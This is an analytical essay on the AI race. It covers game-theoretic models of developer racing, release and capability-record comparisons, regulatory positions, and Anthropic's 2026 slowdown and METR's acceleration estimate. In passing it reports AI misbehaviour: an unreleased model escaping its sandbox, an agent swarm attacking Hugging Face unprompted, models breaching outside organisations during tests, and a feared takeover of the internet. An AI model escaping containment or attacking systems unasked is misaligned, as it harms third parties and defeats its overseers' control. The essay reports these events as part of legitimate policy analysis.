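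The LessWrong post uses a simpler game, in which nothing bad happens if nobody builds and a second builder adds no further danger. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. That threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if they are equally large. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10 percent, and concludes that cooperation should be possible given the executives' own views. That may be right, but it requires an assumption about how bad they think doom would be, which can't be inferred from their probabilities.

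All these results depend on how much a company's own choice changes the danger. Suppose the probability of catastrophe were 20 percent whatever either company did. Every cell in the first table would then contain the same −0.20c, which would cancel out of every comparison, so even a developer with an enormous c would build fast. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this result in a model of the decision to wait or deploy, in which the size of the potential disaster doesn't affect the players' choices. Assuming a fixed probability is the extreme form of the claim that others would build it anyway. If a developer fully believes that claim, its fear, however sincere, gives it no reason to slow down. A developer that thinks its own speed matters a little, as in the game above, will slow down alone only if its c is large.

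### Three models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

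They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all teams choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and on those occasions the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

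s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80 percent chance. If the two teams' enmity is halved, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Every team in this model knows the odds exactly. If the teams reported them honestly, their p(doom) would be highest in the races where they took the fewest precautions, because the race itself raises the odds. Enmity matters as much as fear does. On the scale of the two-company game, where losing is worth 0 and winning 1, an enmity of e corresponds to c = (1 − e)/e, so c is 1 when enmity is 0.5 and 9 when it is 0.1. Even if two developers find a catastrophe equally dreadful, one that would be almost as pleased by a rival's success as by its own has much more reason to be careful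 than one that would hate to lose to a particular rival.

The model is severe because teams choose once, cannot make agreements, and any increase in safety reduces their speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also makes safety compete with speed, but lets firms divide limited resources between the two. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of doom and delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the risk rises.

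They also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence when the number of firms is below a critical level, but that firms keep racing above that level even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. The developer with c = 3 in the two-company game is in this position when its rival races, because racing is worth −0.20 to it and slowing down alone is worth −0.28.

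Firms in this trap may want regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies can support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company that spends heavily on development is also not always ignoring the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but when there are few enough firms it also lowers the risk of doom, because each can devote more to safety.

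Economists disagree about what one company can achieve by slowing down alone. In the Chicago model, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer course should lead its rivals to slow down too, which can benefit all of them. Gan is less hopeful. With three developers, if one adopts the speed that would be best for all, the others slow only part of the way to that speed. If one slows down only slightly, its rivals also slow down when the winner's prize is more than three times what each surviving developer keeps anyway, but speed up when it is less. A worried chief executive who expected rivals to speed up would have reason to keep racing and ask for a common rule.

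*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, instead of choosing one speed and keeping to it. Speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, the maximum, and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate that either stays constant or rises as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

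Each firm can race at speed 1 or pace itself at speed g, staying level with the threshold and running no risk. If both race, their profits grow faster than under joint pacing by (1 − g)(α − β), because each firm's progress hurts the other. A firm that slows to g while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress goes on hurting it. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", a single rate of disaster that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

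| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between the two amounts | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm has a small lead. If it slows until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. If the rival instead slows down once it catches up, the same decision by a leader with the same view of the danger leads to permanent safety.

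This model is the most encouraging of the three because even firms that care only about profit can restrain themselves when the danger is high enough. That also means a pause does not prove that a firm cares about harm to others. Firms that did care would find pacing easier to sustain, so real concern should have some effect. The model's main weakness is that it assumes the safety threshold rises by itself at a known speed. In reality, developers do much of the safety research, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

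Two models of AI races seem to disagree about information. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent once teams learn their own capabilities, and it is also 67 percent if they learn each other's. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, secrecy causes trouble because a firm can race internally and build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can last only if firms learn of each other's internal progress soon enough. The models differ because Armstrong's teams make a single choice and can use the information only to judge how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch a rival cheating and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the truth for developers that release one model after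 another, so a developer that wants others to slow down should also want outsiders to inspect unreleased models.

### What the theory predicts

In the two-company game, replacing a race with a joint slowdown is worth 0.075 + 0.15c to each company. This is positive for every c and grows with c, so all three developers would gain from a rule that bound both companies, and the most fearful would gain the most. But slowing down alone while a rival races benefits a company only when c is above 4.6. Gan's scenario contains a similar gap. To justify another month of delay, the reduction in danger must be 33 times as large for a competing developer as for a rule covering everyone, even though both calculations use the same estimate of the danger.

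Stated fear should therefore predict support for joint limits better than it predicts unilateral restraint. Public statements in 2026 fit this. Axios reported that in June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and that in July Altman said pacing was "in everyone's interest". But such statements are a weak test, because supporting a rule that does not yet exist commits a company to little. A company may also want rules for selfish reasons. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms. Even the developer with c = 1 gains from a joint slowdown, so support for one is poor evidence of unusual concern.

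The theory allows some unilateral restraint. A leader may slow down because it expects its rival to stop once it catches up. A developer may also fear catastrophe so much, or mind losing so little, that it slows down whatever its rival does. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is compatible with either explanation. But the theory gives no reason to expect worried developers to keep slowing down while their rivals keep racing.

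This explanation could fit any schedule, however, if one inferred c from that same schedule. A fair test has to take a developer's views from statements it made before the decision. The prediction would then fail if the developers that voiced the most fear repeatedly slowed down alone, at a real loss and without an accident or a law forcing them to, but did no more than others to obtain joint limits. It would also fail if those developers lobbied against enforceable limits that would bind their rivals equally, while developers that voiced little fear supported such limits.

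A slowdown by rivals that outsiders could verify would be a more direct test of conditional restraint. A developer that had asked for joint action, or had promised to pause if its rivals did, should then slow down too. If it took the lead instead, either it would race whatever its rivals did, or it did not trust the verification. A delay by a developer that voices little fear would be less informative, since it may be waiting to learn from its rivals' mistakes, as Choi and colleagues describe.

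## Do the developers that voice more concern move more slowly?

The developers that voice the most concern have not been the slowest to build. Anthropic's leaders warn about catastrophe more consistently than any other developer's, but in 2025 the company released new top models more often than Google or Meta, and only OpenAI has set more capability records. The comparison is rough because it covers only six companies and there is no agreed measure of concern or pace.

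### How the companies talk about catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) systematically compares what developers say about catastrophe. The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. One of its 37 indicators covers whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they raise the subject themselves with evidence and analysis. The criteria are how often, how specifically and how prominently they do so. The indicator draws on blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but excludes technical papers and safety frameworks. That exclusion is useful here because it keeps what companies say separate from what they do.

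The indicator is one of ten in a domain called Information Sharing, which a panel of seven experts grades as a whole. The others include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it signed a European code of practice and whether it filled in the institute's own survey. The experts weight the indicators as they like, so Anthropic's B+ and OpenAI's B- don't show how much concern each company voices. The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades, and one of the ten indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence.

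The written evidence is more useful than the grades. The table below lists companies from most to least vocal, but the order is approximate because the Future of Life Institute does not rank companies on this indicator.

| Company | What the company and its leaders say publicly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warns consistently and without prompting | Amodei put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25% |
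| Google DeepMind | Its leaders discuss extreme risks regularly, but Google's do not | Hassabis called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous" |
| OpenAI | Mentions extreme risks sometimes, and Altman has become slightly more optimistic | Altman wrote in 2025 that the transition would feel "impressive but manageable" |
| xAI | The company is silent, but Musk warns often | Musk said in 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI going bad |
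| Meta | Said little for years, and has said more since its leadership changed in 2025 | Zuckerberg in 2024 called deception by AI a "longer-term theoretical" risk |
| DeepSeek | The chief executive rarely speaks, but researchers have begun to | Chen Deli warned in 2025 that the end of human work would shake society |

DeepSeek's place at the bottom may have little to do with its views. According to the institute, which cites Reuters, Beijing told the company not to engage with the media without approval. Chen's warning was also about jobs rather than extinction. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. No leader of the other eight companies signed it. Z.ai still develops new models, but this doesn't contradict his signature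 because the ban he called for would apply to every developer.

### Releases and records

Release dates give the simplest measure of pace. The gaps below are averages between models that each company presented as a new best or a major update to it:

| Company | Main releases in 2025 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Opus 4.5 (November) | 3 months |
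| OpenAI | o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.2 (December) | 4 months |
| xAI | Grok 3 (February), Grok 4 (July), Grok 4.1 (November) | 4–5 months |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January), V3.1 (August), V3.2 (December) | 5 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) | 8 months |
| Meta | Llama 4 (April), then Muse Spark in April 2026 | 12 months |

The order depends on which releases one counts. OpenAI also released GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5.1 in November, and counting them would put it ahead of Anthropic. A company that releases many small updates may also be making less progress than one that releases a large improvement once a year.

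The companies kept up the pace in 2026. By June, Anthropic had reached Opus 4.7 and OpenAI GPT-5.5. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, and new versions of Grok and Meta's Muse Spark also appeared. Meta's gap between releases had therefore shrunk from a year to about three months, while its statements about catastrophic risk became more frequent. A new leadership team probably caused both changes.

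Capability records measure progress more directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines the results of dozens of tests into a single score for each model, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's tables to September 2026, 26 models have set a new record since GPT-4:

| Company | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 73% |
| Anthropic | 5 | 19% |
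| Google | 2 | 8% |
| Meta, xAI and DeepSeek | 0 | 0% |

The count stops in September, so it may miss later records. It also overstates OpenAI's lead. OpenAI set four of the first five records by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but two of those were set by o3 and o3-pro, versions of the same model. Some of the margins were also small. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, against 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro two weeks earlier. Epoch's 90 percent confidence intervals for the two scores overlap, and the 2.5-point gap equals about two months of progress, since the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year.

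Globaia, a website that charts the same data, counts 12 times that the record passed from one company to another. That is compatible with Epoch's tables, since OpenAI's rivals set seven of the records and each could account for up to two changes, one when the rival took the lead and one when it lost it. The 12 changes suggest a closer contest than OpenAI's 19 records out of 26 would imply.

Counting records also misses models that a company keeps for internal use, so companies that hold back releases may look more restrained than they are.

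Developers could also be ranked by computing power, but public totals rarely separate chips used for training from chips used to answer customers' questions. Spending on computing is also a poor predictor of which developers set records. xAI raised $20 billion in a single round, and Meta can fund its data centres from one of the world's most profitable advertising businesses, but neither has set a record.

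### Who delayed what, and why

The ranking looks very different if one counts delays instead of releases, because most of the well-documented delays of 2026 were at the two companies with the most records.

| Company | Delay or restriction in 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restricted access to its Mythos model | Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself |
| Anthropic | Suspended Fable 5 within days of its June release | The US Commerce Department ordered it on national-security grounds |
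| OpenAI | Gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" before July | The US government asked for time to assess it |
| OpenAI | Paused frontier training in August | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox |
| Meta | Delayed one of its models | Zuckerberg cited safety, while press reports cited performance |

Anthropic's later postponement of pretraining belongs on the list too. But these delays are weak evidence that worried companies are more careful. A company has to build a dangerous model before it can hold one back, so a developer a year behind the frontier may have had nothing to delay. The US government also initiated two of the five decisions, which would probably have happened whatever the companies' leaders believed.

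The reasons companies give may also be incomplete. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed several other explanations for the summer's slowdown, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before selling shares to the public. He also thought the companies might be afraid of losing control of what they were building, and all of these explanations could be true at once.

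### Why fear and speed can go together

The leading companies voice more concern than Meta or DeepSeek, but this doesn't show that concern makes a company build faster. A belief that very powerful AI is close may cause both the concern and the speed.

Suppose two chief executives agree that powerful AI, once built, would have a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks there is a 90 percent chance that someone will build it within ten years, and the other thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe within ten years are 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5 percent and 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 percent. The first executive's estimate is more than four times as high, although they agree about how dangerous the technology is. The first also has much more reason to spend billions building it, because he or she thinks the work is more likely to produce a very valuable product.

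Executives at both ends of this pattern fit it. Amodei, who gave the 25 percent estimate, is also 90 to 95 percent confident that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, considers warnings of extreme risk a distraction, and the Future of Life Institute quotes him dismissing talk of artificial general intelligence as "about creating God". Mensch's doubts about the technology could explain his lack of fear and part of the modest ambition of Mistral, which has set no records, although the company also has far less money than its American rivals.

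Separating the effect of leaders' worry from the effect of their timelines requires comparing companies whose leaders expect powerful AI equally soon but differ in how dangerous they think it is. OpenAI's Altman and Google's Hassabis come closest. Altman said in 2026 that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do, and Hassabis has said that general intelligence is a "handful of years away". Hassabis has lately sounded the more worried of the two, and Google has set far fewer records than OpenAI. This is consistent with worry slowing a company down, but it is only one pair, and Google had other reasons for falling behind.

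Developers' money and talent also vary independently of their concern about catastrophic risk. OpenAI had a head start with ChatGPT. Google developed much of the underlying technology and had ample money, yet lost its lead more than once.

The sample is also biased, because it contains only people who decided to build. People who stayed out of the industry because they feared catastrophe do not appear in these tables. The worried people in the sample found some argument for building anyway, such as the case for having a careful company at the frontier. So even if worry usually discourages people from building AI, the leaders of frontier developers could show no sign of it.

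### Musk and xAI

Elon Musk is the clearest case of a leader whose conduct seems to contradict his warnings. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter and incorporated xAI. That September he told US senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". In 2026 he told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all".

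He did not strictly break the letter's terms by founding xAI, because its first model, Grok-1, appeared in November 2023 and was weaker than GPT-4. But he had entered a race that he had just asked others to suspend, and xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 within two years.

xAI's safety practices don't match its founder's statements about risk either. The Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade in 2026 and moved it from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI has published thresholds for dangerous capabilities but has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one, so it could still release that model on schedule.

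Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. About an hour later, Musk quoted it with the comment "Dario is right", according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Berkowitz called this a shock because Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed one in 2023. Outsiders could learn almost nothing from that signature about what he would do himself.

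Musk's new endorsement did not commit xAI to much. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises Amodei's plan as three steps, two of which depend on agreement with other companies or governments. Musk could agree with all of this and keep training larger models until the others signed up, so xAI's chip orders would be a better guide to its next release than his endorsement.

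### Zuckerberg and Meta

Mark Zuckerberg did not sign the 2023 statements, but a 2024 interview gives some indication of his views. He takes misuse seriously and sees loss of control as remote. He said he worried less about AI deceiving people than about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", such as a hostile government. He thought concern about biological weapons made sense, but said that Meta concentrated on the risks it could already see.

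In September 2026, when the heads of Meta's rivals were endorsing a slower pace, he said the industry did not need to slow down together. He also said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety, but other reports attributed the delay to the model's performance.

If Zuckerberg's explanation is right, one of the least worried leaders in the industry slowed down alone while rejecting a collective slowdown. That would count against the theory that developers mostly want joint limits and avoid unilateral restraint. The two choices would be consistent, since one can believe that each company should fix its own models and that no shared limit on speed is needed. If the other reports are right, Meta waited until it had a better product, and the delay is not evidence of anyone's views on catastrophic risk.

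Both explanations could be partly true, because a model can fail a safety test and also perform worse than its designers hoped. Records of what engineers did during the delay would help. Work on strengthening a finished model's safeguards would favor the safety explanation, while retraining the model to score higher would favor the performance explanation. Without such records, the delay shouldn't be treated as evidence for either side.

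Meta's other leaders sound different from Zuckerberg, so a forecaster would have to decide whose view to treat as Meta's. Before Alexandr Wang joined to run its superintelligence laboratory, he co-wrote a paper warning that rogue actors could use superintelligent systems to engineer bioweapons. Yann LeCun, who left in November 2025, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index listed him among Meta's leading voices.

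### Hassabis and Google

The same difficulty is worse at Google. Hassabis said in October 2023 that the world must treat the risks of AI as seriously as climate change and respond with less delay. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google as a whole, said at a summit in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. In an interview, he praised recursive self-improvement as a way to speed up creation. Many researchers regard it as the most likely route to losing control of AI.

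Hassabis proposed a standards body in July 2026, and other AI leaders endorsed it. On 12 September, he was the last of the three rival leaders to support Amodei, nine hours after the essay came out. He wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". By then, according to Berkowitz, he was chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet. He presumably has influence in both roles, but it is less clear that he could stop a release that Pichai wanted.

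Google has moved more slowly than OpenAI or Anthropic by both measures, with longer gaps between its main models in 2025 and only two records. But the timing doesn't suggest that concern about risk held it back. After its early stumbles, Google caught up so thoroughly that some observers worried it was pulling away for good, and then it fell behind again in 2026. Hassabis was voicing concern both when Google was gaining on its rivals and when it was losing ground, so his concern can't explain the change. Siegler suspected that Google fell behind because of a mixture of internal politics, lack of focus and attention to other parts of AI.

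His proposal didn't require Google to wait either, because a standards body can delay a release only once it exists and has agreed on what to test.

### Support for rules

Theory suggests that worry should show up more clearly in support for joint limits than in a company's own schedule. The Future of Life Institute records positions on four state bills, which allow a modest test:

| Bill | In favour | Against | No public position |
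|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Musk, and Anthropic cautiously | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | — |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | A trade group that represents Google | OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | — | Meta, through affiliated groups, and industry groups tied to Google | xAI (nothing recorded for Anthropic or OpenAI) |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | A trade group whose members include Google and Meta | xAI |

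Anthropic and Musk, who have warned about catastrophe most persistently, were the two that supported SB 1047, the strictest bill, in 2024. Meta, which had said least about catastrophe, lobbied against it. Musk's fears don't predict xAI's schedule, but they would have helped predict his support for a bill that would also have bound his rivals. Google is the main exception, because it opposed the bill even though Hassabis sounded worried throughout.

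The match is weak evidence at best. These bills dealt with matters such as testing, disclosure and accident reporting, and none limited how fast a company could train its next model. A trade group's position can also differ from a particular member's.

Support for an actual pause is even harder to interpret. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all said they could support one, but only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of them specified what would trigger the pause or end it. Leaders with very different levels of worry could support a pause on those terms, confident that it would not happen soon.

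### What six companies can show

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula for n companies is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks. For six companies this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35.

With six companies, the rank correlation between concern and pace must be at least 0.89, in either direction, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Six companies can be ranked in 720 orders, all equally likely if concern and pace were unrelated, and 24 of those orders (3.3 percent) give a correlation that strong. The next possible value is 0.83, and chance produces a correlation at least that strong 5.8 percent of the time. With five companies, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant, because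 swapping one neighbouring pair lowers the correlation to 0.90, and chance produces a correlation at least that strong 8.3 percent of the time.

The correlation between concern and capability records is 0.76, using the approximate order of concern in the first table and giving the three companies without records the same rank. More vocal companies tended to set more records, but the correlation falls short of 0.89. It also depends heavily on where xAI is ranked. The table puts xAI fourth because the company says nothing official about catastrophe, but it could reasonably be ranked second based on Musk's own warnings, which would lower the correlation to 0.39.

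Failing the test doesn't prove that worry and pace are unrelated, because with so few companies even a fairly strong relationship would often fail. Adding Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral wouldn't help much. With nine companies the threshold would fall to about 0.70, but none of those three has set a record, so the larger sample would mostly show that companies outside the lead rarely set records. The test also assumes that the companies are independent, but they react to one another and to the same accidents.

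Stated concern correlates more strongly with the Future of Life Institute's overall safety grades, which rank Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The correlation is 0.89, just high enough to pass. Worry might therefore affect how carefully a company builds more than how fast. The grades include the information-sharing domain, but leaving it out does not change the order of the six. A bigger problem is that what each company's leaders say may have influenced the reviewers. As before, moving xAI up to second place for stated concern lowers the correlation, here to 0.60.

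## What did Anthropic do before and after it called for a slowdown?

Ten days after Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. By the end of November it had also released two more models, put further general releases on hold and postponed the training of its next one. Comparing Anthropic with itself depends on the order of events, so the table sets out what the company said and did in 2026:

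| Date | What Anthropic said | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Disclosed its response after its models breached outside organisations | Had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay called for slower progress | Committed itself to embedded evaluators |
| 22 September | | Released Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | The prospectus disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month | Had decided on that delay by this date |
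| 9 November | | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | | Listed its shares |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay gave details of the delay | Had put general releases on hold, and adopted a 14-day wait before new models help to build later ones |

### Earlier cases of holding back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it until 14 March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. It said that month that it had chosen to use the model for safety research first, and was releasing it now that public systems had nearly caught up. Anthropic may have given up a great deal by waiting, although nobody knows whether a small company with no consumer product could have matched ChatGPT's success.

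The delay is the best early evidence that worry about a race changed what Anthropic did, but it ended once rivals had released similar systems. Anthropic also went on studying the model and training better ones while it held back the release. Amodei therefore did not contradict his own record when he wrote in 2026 that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because the 2023 pause letter asked companies to stop training, which Anthropic had not done.

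In early 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological and other weapons. People who used the model did somewhat better on related tasks, but every attempt to complete a task from start to finish contained critical failures. Anthropic released the model on 24 February under its ordinary safeguards. In May, it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a model might help with such weapons. The results clearly affected how Anthropic released its models but had much less effect on how often, since it released four top models that year.

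Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in 2026, over the model's ability to exploit software flaws, is harder to interpret. Amodei later wrote that Mythos Preview had proved that AI models were strategically important to nations, and that biological risks might soon follow. But Anthropic's own staff were using models of this class. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes informal polls in which employees said Mythos 5 made them roughly six times as productive. That figure is probably far too high, but the restriction clearly slowed outsiders' access more than it slowed Anthropic's research.

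### The September essay

In the summer, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after its models breached outside organisations during security tests. It disclosed the pause on 31 August, and Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared on 12 September, so nobody could have used the essay to predict the pause. The breaches are the more obvious cause, though a company less concerned about the danger might have reacted less.

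In the essay, Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by turning other people's computers into a lasting network under its control.

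He also explained why he had thought differently in 2023. A slowdown is useful only if researchers can use the time, and the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways that researchers could examine, so extra time had become more valuable.

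The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because it treats technical research as almost the only use of a delay. Governments could have used two or three years from 2023 to write laws and train inspectors. Amodei himself wrote in 2026 that more time would help the public deliberate, which was equally true in 2023. He also gave his explanation later, so it can't establish what influenced him in 2023, when Anthropic was raising money and trying to catch up with OpenAI.

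Amodei promised little that would slow Anthropic unless others acted too. Only the first step of his plan, admitting outside evaluators, applied regardless of what others did, so Anthropic broke no promise by releasing Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company must have finished most of the work on that model before the essay appeared, so the release is weak evidence of how it trained models afterwards. It does show that Anthropic did not think the call for a slowdown required it to hold back a model that was ready to sell.

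Coordination soon became less likely. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, Alberto reported, and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". If Anthropic was willing to slow down only under a common rule, it now had good reason not to slow down.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's pace comes from findings published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and together put in the hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. According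 to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to unreleased models.

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 2 means that the company now makes two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Anthropic had published its own estimates in the system cards of two models, which report their test results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, presents these alongside METR's figure.

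| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |

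METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anyone who looked only at public models would have missed part of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express, one of the unreleased models finished training in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

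The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is the main reason for doubt. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. The index also covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than on messier work. Every estimate in the table is still above 1, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

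METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. On the central estimate, Anthropic is advancing 1.9 times as fast as before. AI would contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of that increase, so without it Anthropic would be advancing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR gives little weight to the staff polls, in which employees said in October that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain on a task doesn't carry over to a whole company.

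Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team did not fully agree. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A company would want to hide such details whether it was worried about a race or simply wanted to win one, so the redactions are not evidence for either motive.

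Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast, but in the private version of the same report called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. The two versions differ little, and the private one put the central estimate just below two. But the dispute was over whether Anthropic had reached two, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

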